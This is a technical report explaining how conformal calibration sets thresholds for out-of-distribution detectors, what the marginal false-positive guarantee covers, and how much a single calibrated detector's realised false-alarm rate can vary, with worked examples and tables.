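# Conformal calibration of out-of-distribution detectors: what a marginal false-positive guarantee does and does not promise

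## Out-of-distribution scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than the one the model was built for. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still return one of its ten labels when given a photograph of a house number. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier, computes an anomaly score for each input, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting that threshold using only a held-out set of normal inputs. It guarantees that the detector will flag a new normal input with probability at most α (alpha), a rate the user picks in advance.

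The probability in this guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs, so a particular detector with a fixed threshold can have a false-positive rate above α. The guarantee also covers only normal inputs, so it does not guarantee a minimum share of abnormal inputs that the detector will catch.

### Why a classifier needs a detector

An ordinary classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead for one logit becomes near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to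 a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call such confident wrong predictions "silent failures", which are hard to notice from the output alone.

The confidence is misleading as a probability, but Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that OOD inputs tend to get lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified inputs. A detector needs only a tendency like this and a threshold.

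### One image through the detector

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares two scores on a pair of images. The classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Their maximum softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, which hardly separates them. The energy, a different score computed from the same logits, was −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and −7.11 for the house number. Higher energy means more anomalous.

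Now suppose the threshold is −9. The CIFAR-10 image scores below it and passes, but the detector flags the house number, which scores above it. With a threshold of −12 the detector would flag both images, and with −6 it would flag neither. The network and the score are the same in all three cases.

The softmax probabilities don't show the difference because they depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged but lowers the energy by that constant. The published numbers imply that the largest logit was about 11.2 for the CIFAR-10 image and about 7.1 for the house number, but dividing by the total removes this difference.

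Four scores recur in the literature. In this report, a higher score s(x) always means a more anomalous input x, although several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

- Maximum softmax probability: s(x) = −max p(k | x), the negative of the largest class probability.
- Energy: s(x) = −log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x)), where f₁ to f_K are the logits. (The general formula has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.)
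- Mahalanobis distance: s(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c), where h(x) is the vector of activations in some layer, μ_c is the mean of that vector for class c, and Σ is a shared covariance matrix. The score is the distance to the closest class mean, corrected for how the activations spread. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) combines such distances from several layers.
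- Nearest-neighbour distance: s(x) = the distance from x to its k-th nearest training input, measured between activation vectors from the next-to-last layer after scaling each to length one, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022).

Many more scores exist, and none is best everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that under strong shifts, scores that use the geometry of the activations did best on convolutional networks, while the scores that stayed competitive on a vision transformer were one based on gradients and one based on reconstruction error. Current detectors also still fail badly on hard cases. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, that show none of those classes. They ran 21 scores on eight supervised classifiers,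 along with further detectors on vision-language models. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the normal images, every combination also accepted at least 51% of the OOD images. Conformal calibration works with any of these scores, good or bad, because it uses only the order of their values.

### Two errors, and a trap in their names

An in-distribution (ID) input is one drawn from the distribution that the calibration data represent. In this report, "false positive", or "false alarm", always means an ID input that the detector flags. A missed detection is an OOD input that it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs flagged, and the detection rate, or power, is the share of OOD inputs flagged.

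Much of the OOD literature reverses these terms by treating "in-distribution" as the positive class, so that a false positive is an OOD input the detector accepts. The most common headline number, FPR95, is usually defined as the share of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 51.04% for the softmax score and 33.01% for energy with their CIFAR-10 network, which correspond to OOD detection rates of about 49% and 67%. Both detectors flag 5% of ID inputs by construction, but a reader who mistakes FPR95 for a false-alarm rate might conclude that the energy detector flags a third of them.

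Even the label "FPR95" does not reliably identify which error it measures. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines it as the rate at which ID samples are taken for OOD. The conformal literature also varies in which class counts as positive. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, count OOD inputs as positive. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, count ID inputs as positive, and *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) in effect does the same. A benchmark metric in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) matches the convention used here, since it fixes the share of ID inputs flagged and reports the share of OOD inputs caught.

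| Source | Positive class | Term | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; Rozumnyi and colleagues | ID | FPR95, FPR@95 | OOD inputs accepted, when 95% of ID inputs pass |
| *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* | ID (valid samples) | FPR | Invalid samples accepted, at a conformal threshold with α = 0.05 |
| Novello and colleagues | OOD | FPR@TPR95 | ID inputs flagged, when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs |
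| Kaur and colleagues | ID | FNR, false detection rate | ID inputs flagged |
| *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* | OOD | TPR5 | OOD inputs flagged, when the detector flags 5% of ID inputs |

Kaur and colleagues also shorten "false detection rate" to FDR. In statistics, FDR normally stands for the false discovery rate, which is a different quantity. It is the expected share of flags that are wrong, so it depends on how common OOD inputs are.

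### Choosing a threshold without conformal calibration

Researchers often compare scores without choosing a threshold. They vary the threshold across its whole range, plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate (the ROC curve), and report the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced it to OOD detection because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". It is also the same whichever class is called positive, provided the scores are negated when the classes are swapped.

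But anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a point on the curve, and the area under it does not determine which one. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change every sensible threshold. The score with the higher AUROC can even perform worse at the chosen threshold. With SVHN as the OOD data, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.89% for softmax and 90.96% for energy. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, softmax missed 48% of the SVHN images and energy missed 36%. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, gives the same warning about AUROC values above 90%.

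The crudest way to choose a threshold is to fix a raw value, for example by flagging any input whose maximum softmax probability falls below 0.8. But the same value means different things for different networks. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network gave photographs of scenes an average confidence of 72%, while a digit network averaged 89% across all its OOD sets. A threshold of 0.8 falls between these averages. Energies and distances do not even have a natural scale on which to choose a round number.

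Setting the threshold at a percentile of reference scores solves the problem of scale. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the nearest-neighbour distance of each of n reference points, sorts the distances, and takes the one in position n(1 − α) as the threshold, so that a fraction α of the reference points lies beyond it. If the reference points are the training data, this threshold is likely to be too low, because the network has already fitted those points. Training with the usual loss pushes energy down on the training examples, as Liu and colleagues show, and new ID inputs will tend to score somewhat higher. The detector then flags more than a fraction α of the ID inputs it receives in use.

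Taking the percentile over held-out ID inputs removes this bias. This is the plain method closest to a conformal threshold, which differs by a small correction to the rank. The percentile is still estimated from a finite sample, and Novello and colleagues point out that using the observed ID distribution in place of the true one can overstate the evidence that an input is OOD.

The remaining option is to collect some known OOD examples, draw the ROC curve, and choose the point that best balances the two errors. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which deals with arc welding, does this with misclassified validation samples in place of OOD examples. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that detector performance can vary significantly with the OOD dataset used for tuning, and real OOD inputs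 may resemble none of the candidate datasets. Tuning for balance also doesn't set the false-positive rate to a chosen level. ID data are enough to hold false alarms to a tolerable level, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) observes, but OOD data are needed to trade false alarms against misses.

### Calibration data and exchangeability

Conformal calibration starts with a calibration set of n ID inputs that were not used to train the network or design the score. One runs these inputs through the trained network and records their scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses about 500 fresh examples in its introductory case.

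The method assumes that the calibration inputs and the new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool of images, which are not independent. If the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable and the scoring function does not depend on which one is new, the new input's score is as likely to be the highest as any of the others. Calibrating on training inputs violates the second condition, because the network was fitted to those n inputs but not to the new one.

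In statistical terms, the detector tests the null hypothesis that a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, and flagging the input means rejecting that hypothesis. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) note in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a failure to reject the null is not evidence for it, so an input that passes has not been shown to come from the calibration distribution.

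They also object to this null hypothesis as a definition of the problem. In their view, it describes the older task of outlier detection, whereas OOD detection should find outputs that one should not trust, which depends on the model as well as the input. This objection has some merit. The images of Rozumnyi and colleagues are OOD in the sense that they belong to none of the 1,000 classes, yet all of them came from ImageNet's own validation set. They would make up about 1.3% of a calibration set drawn at random from the 50,000 original images, and the conformal guarantee would treat them as normal. So "in-distribution" has to mean whatever the calibration data represent, including their mistakes, which may not be what the classifier handles well.

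### From anomaly detection to neural detectors

Conformal anomaly detection predates its use with deep networks, and Novello and colleagues trace it back to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003. Laxhammar and Falkman named it in 2011. Their version compared each new input with the whole training set and recomputed every training score, which is slow when scores take a lot of computation. Their inductive version of 2015 set aside a separate calibration set, whose scores could be computed once and kept. Neural networks later provided better scores. Cai and Koutsoukos used autoencoders and one-class networks on time series in 2020, and Kaur and colleagues built iDECODe on a network that learns to recognise transformations of ID images, such as rotations and shifts. An input scores high when the network makes large errors in recognising several random transformations of it. With CIFAR-10 as the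 normal data and calibration sets of 1,000 images, the share of normal images flagged stayed at or below the target on average, for targets from 5% to 50%. The conformal step did not improve the ranking of inputs. Against SVHN, the score based on a single transformation had an AUROC of 92.86% with or without the conformal step, and adding up the scores from five transformations raised the AUROC to 95.70%. Novello and colleagues later applied conformal corrections to the standard OOD scores and to the benchmark metrics computed from them.

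## How a conformal threshold is computed

A conformal threshold is one of the calibration scores, unless the calibration set is too small for the chosen α. The method sorts these scores and usually picks the one a single place away from the ordinary percentile. A short counting argument shows why this choice is enough to keep the false-positive rate at or below α on average.

### The rule

1. Train the network, fix the score function s, and choose α.
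2. Compute the scores of the n calibration inputs with the trained network.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and take the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is larger than n, set the threshold to infinity.
5. Flag a new input if its score is strictly above the threshold.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, which rounds up to k = 951. The threshold is the 951st-lowest score, which is the 50th-highest.

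The network must stay the same from step 2 onwards. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) does its final calibration after training, because the model is then a fixed function. Scores recorded during training come from a network that is still changing, so they are not comparable with the finished network's scores on new inputs. For the same reason, a deployed network needs a new calibration after fine-tuning. Calibration never requires retraining, however. The Python package that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) present in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* can use held-out normal data to calibrate a detector that is already in use.

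The analyst also has to choose α and the score before looking at the calibration scores. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* to test whether a language model has memorised a passage, and they state this condition explicitly in their proof. If someone tries several scores on the calibration set and keeps the one with the most convenient threshold, the proof no longer applies.

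Angelopoulos and Bates describe the threshold as the quantile of the calibration scores at level k/n, which is mathematically the k-th lowest score. Their tutorial computes it using NumPy's quantile function with the option "higher", which can return a different score. NumPy numbers the positions from 0 to n − 1 and rounds up, so for n = 1,000 and k = 951 it returns the 952nd-lowest score. The error is harmless, since a higher threshold only lowers the false-positive rate, but sorting the scores and taking the k-th entry avoids it.

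### Why the average rate stays below α

With nine calibration inputs and α = 0.1, k = 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. A new ID input adds a tenth score. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest, because the ten inputs are exchangeable. The detector flags the new input only if its score is the highest, which happens with probability 1/10.

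The general argument is the same. The new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so

P(new score ≤ k-th lowest calibration score) = k/(n + 1).

The probability of a false alarm is therefore (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at most α. Rounding up raises k by less than 1, so the probability is also greater than α − 1/(n + 1). *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states both bounds and calls the result "almost exact control". With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the probability is 50/1001, or 4.995%.

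The n + 1 is there because n scores divide the number line into n + 1 intervals, including the one below the lowest score and the one above the highest. On average, each interval contains the same share of the ID distribution. With 1,000 calibration scores, there are 50 scores above the 950th but 51 intervals. A plain percentile is based on the number of scores, so it underestimates how often a new ID input will land above the threshold.

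The calibration set cannot be used to check its own threshold. When the threshold is the 951st-lowest of 1,000 calibration scores, the detector flags exactly 49 of the calibration inputs, or 4.9%. Cooper and colleagues note that this in-sample rate follows from the rank alone, so it is the same for any network, score or data. Measuring the false-positive rate requires ID inputs that were not used for calibration.

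### The p-value form

Many papers state the same rule in terms of a conformal p-value, which gives the new input's place among the calibration scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x when p(x) ≤ α. Magesh and colleagues use this formula for neural OOD detectors. If 12 of 1,000 calibration inputs score at least as high as x, then p(x) = 13/1001, or about 0.013, so the detector flags x at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01.

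To see that the two forms always agree, let C be the number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x). Then p(x) ≤ α means that 1 + C ≤ α(n + 1). Since the left side is a whole number, we can round the right side down to n + 1 − k, and the condition becomes C ≤ n − k. If s(x) is above the k-th lowest score, only the n − k scores ranked after that one can be at least as high as s(x), so the condition holds. If s(x) is at or below the k-th lowest score, C counts that score as well as the n − k ranked after it, so C is at least n − k + 1 and the condition fails.

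The 1 in the numerator counts the new input, whose score is one of the n + 1 in the ranking. Without it, any input that scored above the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it however small α was, even though a normal input scores that high with probability 1/(n + 1).

Converting scores to p-values puts energies, distances and probabilities on one scale and lets users apply different values of α to the same output. But p-values computed from n calibration inputs move in steps of 1/(n + 1), which limits their resolution. With 1,000 calibration inputs, every α from 4.995% up to just below 5.095% gives the same threshold.

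Novello and colleagues give OOD inputs high scores, but their printed p-value formula counts the calibration scores that are less than or equal to the new one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022), which they cite as their source, uses this formula correctly because it gives outliers low scores. With Novello and colleagues' scores, the most anomalous input possible would get a p-value of 1 and the most ordinary one a p-value of 1/(n + 1), so the detector would flag the most ordinary inputs. This looks like a misprint, since an identity later in their paper has the inequality the right way round.

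A programmer who copied the printed formula might not notice that it flags the wrong end of the scores. A new normal input's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so flagging the lowest α of scores gives the same false-positive guarantee as flagging the highest. The mistake would show only on OOD inputs, almost none of which the detector would catch if the score separated them well from normal inputs.

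### How much the correction changes

A simpler threshold is the ordinary percentile of the same held-out scores, the score in position n(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number if necessary. Its average false-positive rate follows from the same rank argument, so we can compare the two thresholds directly. The values in the table are for scores with no ties.

| n | α | Conformal threshold | Mean FPR | Plain threshold | Mean FPR |
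|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 951st lowest | 50/1001 = 4.995% | 950th lowest | 51/1001 = 5.095% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 4,996th lowest | 5/5001 = 0.100% | 4,995th lowest | 6/5001 = 0.120% |
| 100 | 1% | 100th lowest (the highest) | 1/101 = 0.99% | 99th lowest | 2/101 = 1.98% |
| 50 | 1% | none | 0% | 50th lowest (the highest) | 1/51 = 1.96% |

In the first case, the two detectors differ by one false alarm per thousand normal inputs, which hardly anyone would notice. In the third case, the thresholds still differ by one rank, but one rank now changes the false-positive rate by as much as the target itself, so the plain threshold gives about twice the intended rate.

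In the last case, k = ⌈51 × 0.99⌉ = 51, but there are only 50 calibration scores, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never flags anything. This satisfies the guarantee because there are no false positives, but the detector is useless. Even the highest calibration score would be too low a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, because a new normal input exceeds all 50 scores with probability 1/51, or nearly 2%.

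When n(1 − α) is a whole number, the plain threshold's false-positive rate exceeds α by (1 − α)/(n + 1) on average. This excess is roughly 1/(nα) as a fraction of α, where nα is the expected number of calibration inputs above the threshold. If nα is 50, the excess is about 2% of α (a rate of 5.095% instead of 5%). It is about 20% if nα is 5, and the rate roughly doubles if nα is 1. The conformal correction moves the threshold by about one rank from the held-out percentile, and it matters only when nα is small. Chance differences between calibration sets often change the rate by more than this correction does, as the next section shows.

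*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which deals with harmful shifts in the data given to tabular foundation models, sets its threshold at the plain empirical α-quantile of K calibration statistics, without the conformal adjustment for finite samples. It claims a false-alarm rate of α only "up to a finite-K correction". The bound in its proof allows the rate to exceed α by up to 1/(K + 1). This excess is negligible for a large calibration set, but with K = 100 and α = 0.01 it nearly doubles the bound.

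The gap can be any size when the comparison is with a raw cut-off or a percentile of the training scores. Most of the practical benefit therefore comes from using held-out ID data, and the extra rank adds a little.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The detector can flag an input only if k ≤ n, which requires α ≥ 1/(n + 1), or n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs, a 1% target at least 99, and a 0.1% target at least 999. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one image with an unusually high score can raise it so far that the detector misses most OOD inputs.

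Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a cross-conformal method for reusing scarce normal data. It divides the data into folds and fits the detector several times, leaving out a different fold each time. Each input then gets a score from a detector that was not trained on it, and the p-values become finer. This can mean training a deep network many times, and the resulting guarantees depend on the method and are not equivalent to the exact one above. Their package can instead smooth the calibration scores into a continuous curve, which allows arbitrarily small p-values, but they warn that this variant is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. If more ID inputs are available, collecting them is simpler.

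### Equal scores

The rank argument assumed that no two scores are equal, but softmax scores often are. A maximum softmax probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1 in computer arithmetic, so many different images get the same score, −1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found this problem after storing logits as 16-bit numbers, and it remained substantial at the default 32 bits, especially for a vision transformer. At 32 bits, rounding lowered the transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 9% in the related task of detecting inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

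The false-positive guarantee still holds when scores are tied. Cooper and colleagues prove this by assigning each score an independent random number to break ties, which makes the new input equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks again. The conformal p-value instead counts every tied calibration score as if it ranked above the new one. It is therefore never smaller than the tie-broken value, so the detector never flags more often. With ties, (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) is an upper limit on the false-positive rate rather than the exact rate.

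How much tied scores lower the false-positive rate depends on where they fall in the sorted list. Suppose 600 of 1,000 calibration images have a softmax score of exactly −1. These are the most confident predictions, so they fill the bottom of the list, and the 951st score lies well above them. If no higher scores are tied, the false-positive rate is the same as it would be without ties. In one of Cooper and colleagues' experimental settings, 89.6% of the calibration scores were exactly zero, but the threshold was still well above zero because the target rate was 0.1%.

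Suppose that 970 of the 1,000 images have a score of −1. The 951st-lowest score is then −1, so the detector flags only inputs whose confidence is measurably below 1. These are about 3% of normal inputs instead of the permitted 5%. The inequality in the rule has to be strict because no softmax score is lower than −1, and a detector that also flagged scores equal to the threshold would flag every input.

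The false-positive rate is lower, but the detector also passes any OOD input whose confidence rounds to 1. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores removes the ties. This brings the false-positive rate back up to its exact value, but it cannot restore the order that rounding destroyed. It would be better to compute the softmax from 64-bit logits, or to divide the logits by a constant first (temperature scaling), as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends. Any remedy must apply to both calibration and new inputs so that they share the same score function.

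### The marginal guarantee

The rank argument proves that

P(s(X) > k-th lowest calibration score) ≤ α,

where X is a new ID input. Two things in this expression are random. One is the calibration set, which determines the threshold, and the other is X. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal because it averages over both. Magesh and colleagues make this visible by writing it as an expectation. For each possible calibration set there is some probability of a false alarm, and it is the average of these probabilities that stays at or below α.

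Suppose 1,000 laboratories use the same network and score. Each collects its own 1,000 calibration images, sets its own threshold at α = 0.05, and then tests one new normal image. On average, about 50 of the laboratories will flag their image. The guarantee doesn't cover the false-positive rate (FPR) at any one laboratory over the following year. One laboratory's calibration set may give it a realised FPR of 4%, and another's may give it 6%. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about the average researcher may not satisfy any particular one. The proof as it stands doesn't extend to individual laboratories, because once the calibration scores are known, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall into each of the intervals between them.

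The argument does not depend on the quality of the score. Suppose the score is a new random number for each input, drawn without regard to the input itself. The n + 1 numbers are exchangeable, so the rule still applies. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the detector flags 4.995% of normal images on average, and the same percentage of OOD images. A constant score is also valid, since every input ties with the threshold and the detector flags nothing.

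This generality makes the method usable with neural networks, whose score distributions nobody can write down. But it also means that the guarantee is no evidence that a detector can recognize out-of-distribution inputs, a problem discussed in a later section. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the corresponding result for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels for an input. That result holds for any score function, but the textbook still calls the choice of score "the single most important decision" in using the method.

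## How far one calibrated detector can stray from alpha

An operator has one calibration set and therefore one threshold. With that threshold, the detector flags a fixed share of ID inputs, which is its realised FPR. Measuring this share exactly would take an endless supply of ID inputs. But we can calculate its probability distribution before collecting the calibration set, because the distribution depends only on n and α.

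### Why the realised rate follows a Beta distribution

For any ID input, let u be the share of all ID inputs that score higher. An input with u = 0.02 is among the most anomalous 2% of ID inputs. If the scores vary continuously, so that ties don't occur, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, meaning that a fraction r of ID inputs have u at or below r for every r in that range. A calibration set of n independent ID inputs therefore gives n independent uniform values of u, whatever the network and the score.

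The conformal threshold is the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores, which is also the l-th highest, where l = n + 1 − k = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down). Higher scores have lower u, so the threshold's u is the l-th smallest of the n uniform numbers. This u is the share of ID inputs that score above the threshold, which is the realised FPR.

The realised FPR exceeds r only if at most l − 1 of the n uniform numbers are at or below r. Each number falls there with probability r, so their count has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r:

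P(realised FPR > r) = P(Binomial(n, r) ≤ l − 1).

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the result in this form for prediction sets and notes that it follows from the older theory of tolerance regions. Bates and colleagues apply it to outlier detection and write it as a Beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l. The density at r is proportional to r^(l−1) (1 − r)^(n−l), because l − 1 of the uniform numbers must fall below r and n − l above it.

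The mean of this distribution is p = l/(n + 1), the average false-positive rate that the marginal guarantee bounds. The variance is p(1 − p)/(n + 2).

These formulas don't depend on the network or the score, so the detector that scores inputs with random numbers has the same distribution of realised FPR as the best detector in the literature. An operator can therefore compute the spread before collecting any data, but cannot reduce it by training a better network.

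The derivation requires independent calibration inputs and continuous scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that, with ties, the binomial value is an upper bound on the chance of exceeding r rather than the exact chance. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that the distribution changes if the calibration inputs are dependent or if the inputs shift after calibration.

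### How wide the spread is

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, l is 50 and the realised FPR follows Beta(50, 951), which has a mean of 4.995% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. One calibration set in ten gives a rate above about 5.9%, and one in ten gives a rate below about 4.1%. The chance that the realised FPR exceeds 5% is 48.0%, so about 480 of the 1,000 laboratories imagined in the previous section would have a detector that runs above its target, and about 80 would have one that runs above 6%, although all of them followed the procedure correctly.

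In the same case, a threshold set at the plain held-out percentile has a 54% chance of giving a false-positive rate above 5%. The conformal correction lowers the average rate by only about a seventh of the standard deviation, so it barely changes that chance for a single operator with this much data.

The table gives exact results for several combinations of n and α.

| n | α | l | Standard deviation | Chance that FPR > α | Chance that FPR > 1.5α |
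|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 | 5.2 points | 41% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 2.96 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,600 | 10% | 160 | 0.75 points | 49% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 0.69 points | 48% | below 0.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 0.99 points | 37% | 22% |
| 1,600 | 1% | 16 | 0.25 points | 47% | 3.3% |

The chance of exceeding α is below one half in every row, and it is lowest for the smallest values of l. The distribution is skewed because a rate cannot fall below zero but can rise far above α, so a small calibration set exceeds the target less often but by more. With 99 inputs and a 1% target, the realised FPR is more than double the target for 13.5% of calibration sets. With 30 inputs and a 10% target, Ramos and colleagues put the chance of a rate above 20% at about 4%.

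The two rows with 1,600 inputs show why n alone doesn't determine how good a calibration is. Bates and colleagues make this comparison in a figure. At α = 0.1, the realised FPR has only about a 0.5% chance of being a fifth or more above the target, but at α = 0.01, a rate one and a half times the target is still quite possible. The standard deviation of the realised FPR, as a fraction of its mean, is roughly 1/√(nα). With 1,600 inputs, nα is 160 at α = 0.1 and 16 at α = 0.01, so the relative spreads are about 8% and 25%.

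Reducing the relative spread to 10% requires nα to be about 100, which means 2,000 calibration inputs for a 5% target, 10,000 for a 1% target and 100,000 for a 0.1% target. A better way of choosing the threshold would not change the square-root dependence on n. Duchi points out in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that even estimating the error rate of a given predictor from n observations would be no more accurate than this.

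An operator may care about absolute error instead. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, tabulates the smallest calibration set needed for the long-run rate to fall within a chosen distance of the target with a chosen probability. These are some of his values, restated for false alarms.

| α | Permitted distance from α | n for 90% probability | n for 95% | n for 99% |
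|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 1,270 | 1,806 | 3,132 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 5,125 | 7,278 | 12,578 |
| 10% | 1 point | 2,429 | 3,448 | 5,958 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 9,733 | 13,821 | 23,875 |

Halving the permitted distance from alpha takes about four times as many calibration inputs. Keeping within one percentage point takes more data for the 10% target than for the 5% target, because one point is a smaller relative error at 10%.

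### A check on 53 calibration sets

Novello and colleagues demonstrated the law on real images in 2024. They used the extra part of SVHN, about 530,000 images of house numbers, this time as the normal data. They divided it into 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, calibrated at α = 0.1 on each, and measured the share of the remaining 520,000 or so images that each threshold flagged.

The theoretical distribution is Beta(1000, 9001), with a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points, so about 95% of the rates should lie between 9.4% and 10.6%. The histogram of the 53 measured rates had this shape, and a Beta distribution fitted to it had parameters very close to the predicted ones. Each test set was so large that measurement added almost no error.

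The experiment shows the variation with one fixed score and ordinary images, though it could hardly have refuted the law, which is a theorem. Because the calibration and test images came from a single collection, the experiment does not test a deployment in which the inputs differ. Few operators have 10,000 calibration images. With 1,000 images at the same α, the standard deviation would be about 0.95 percentage points.

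### Reading a measured false-positive rate

Operators normally have far fewer than 520,000 images for testing, so the measured rate differs by chance from the realised FPR. Suppose the test uses m fresh ID inputs. For a fixed threshold, the number of flags is binomial. The threshold itself came from a random calibration set, so before calibration, the measured rate has two sources of variance:

- p(1 − p)/(n + 2) from the choice of calibration set
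- p(1 − p)(n + 1)/(m(n + 2)) from the choice of test inputs.

Together they give

Var(measured FPR) = p(1 − p)(n + 1 + m) / (m(n + 2)).

Marques derives the full distribution, called beta-binomial, for exchangeable data without ties.

Suppose someone calibrates with 1,000 inputs at α = 0.05, tests on another 1,000, and finds that the detector flags 58 of them, or 5.8%. The combined standard deviation is 0.97 points, so this result is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. A correctly calibrated detector would produce a measured rate at least this high about 21% of the time, and a rate of 7% or more about 3% of the time. The 5.8% rate is therefore not evidence of a calibration mistake or a broken guarantee.

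The test result is still evidence about this particular detector. By a formula in Marques's proof, after f flags in m test inputs, the probability that the next normal input triggers a flag is (l + f)/(n + 1 + m). Here that is 108/2001, or 5.4%. Given these counts, the realised FPR follows Beta(108, 1893), and the chance that it exceeds 5% has risen from 48% to about 78%. The guarantee still holds, but the operator should expect more than 5% false alarms.

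A larger test set reduces the variance that comes from testing but not the variance that comes from calibration. With m = 10,000 the combined standard deviation falls from 0.97 to 0.72 points, and it cannot fall below the 0.69 points that come from calibration. With m = 100 it is 2.3 points, which makes the test nearly useless for checking a 5% target.

In an experiment on spam filtering, Vovk calibrated prediction sets on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5%, tested them on 1,000 others, and repeated this for eight random splits of one dataset. An error here is a true label missing from the prediction set, but the mathematics is the same. The measured error rates ran from 4.1% to 7.7%, with an average of 5.75%. The combined standard deviation from calibration and testing is again 0.97 points, so most of this range is unremarkable. The 7.7% is more surprising, since a single split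 would give a rate that high only about once in 150 times. The chance that at least one of eight independent splits would do so is about 5%, and Vovk reports that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors.

Averaging over many calibrations is a better way to check the software itself. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend comparing this average with its simulated value, and they treat a clear mismatch as a likely sign of an implementation error.

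### A robotics example

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) uses a conformal OOD detector in a simulated self-driving car. Ten small networks predict a pedestrian's next position, and the detector's score measures how much their predictions differ. When the detector flags the pedestrian's behaviour, the car stops relying on the predictions and plans for anywhere the pedestrian could reach.

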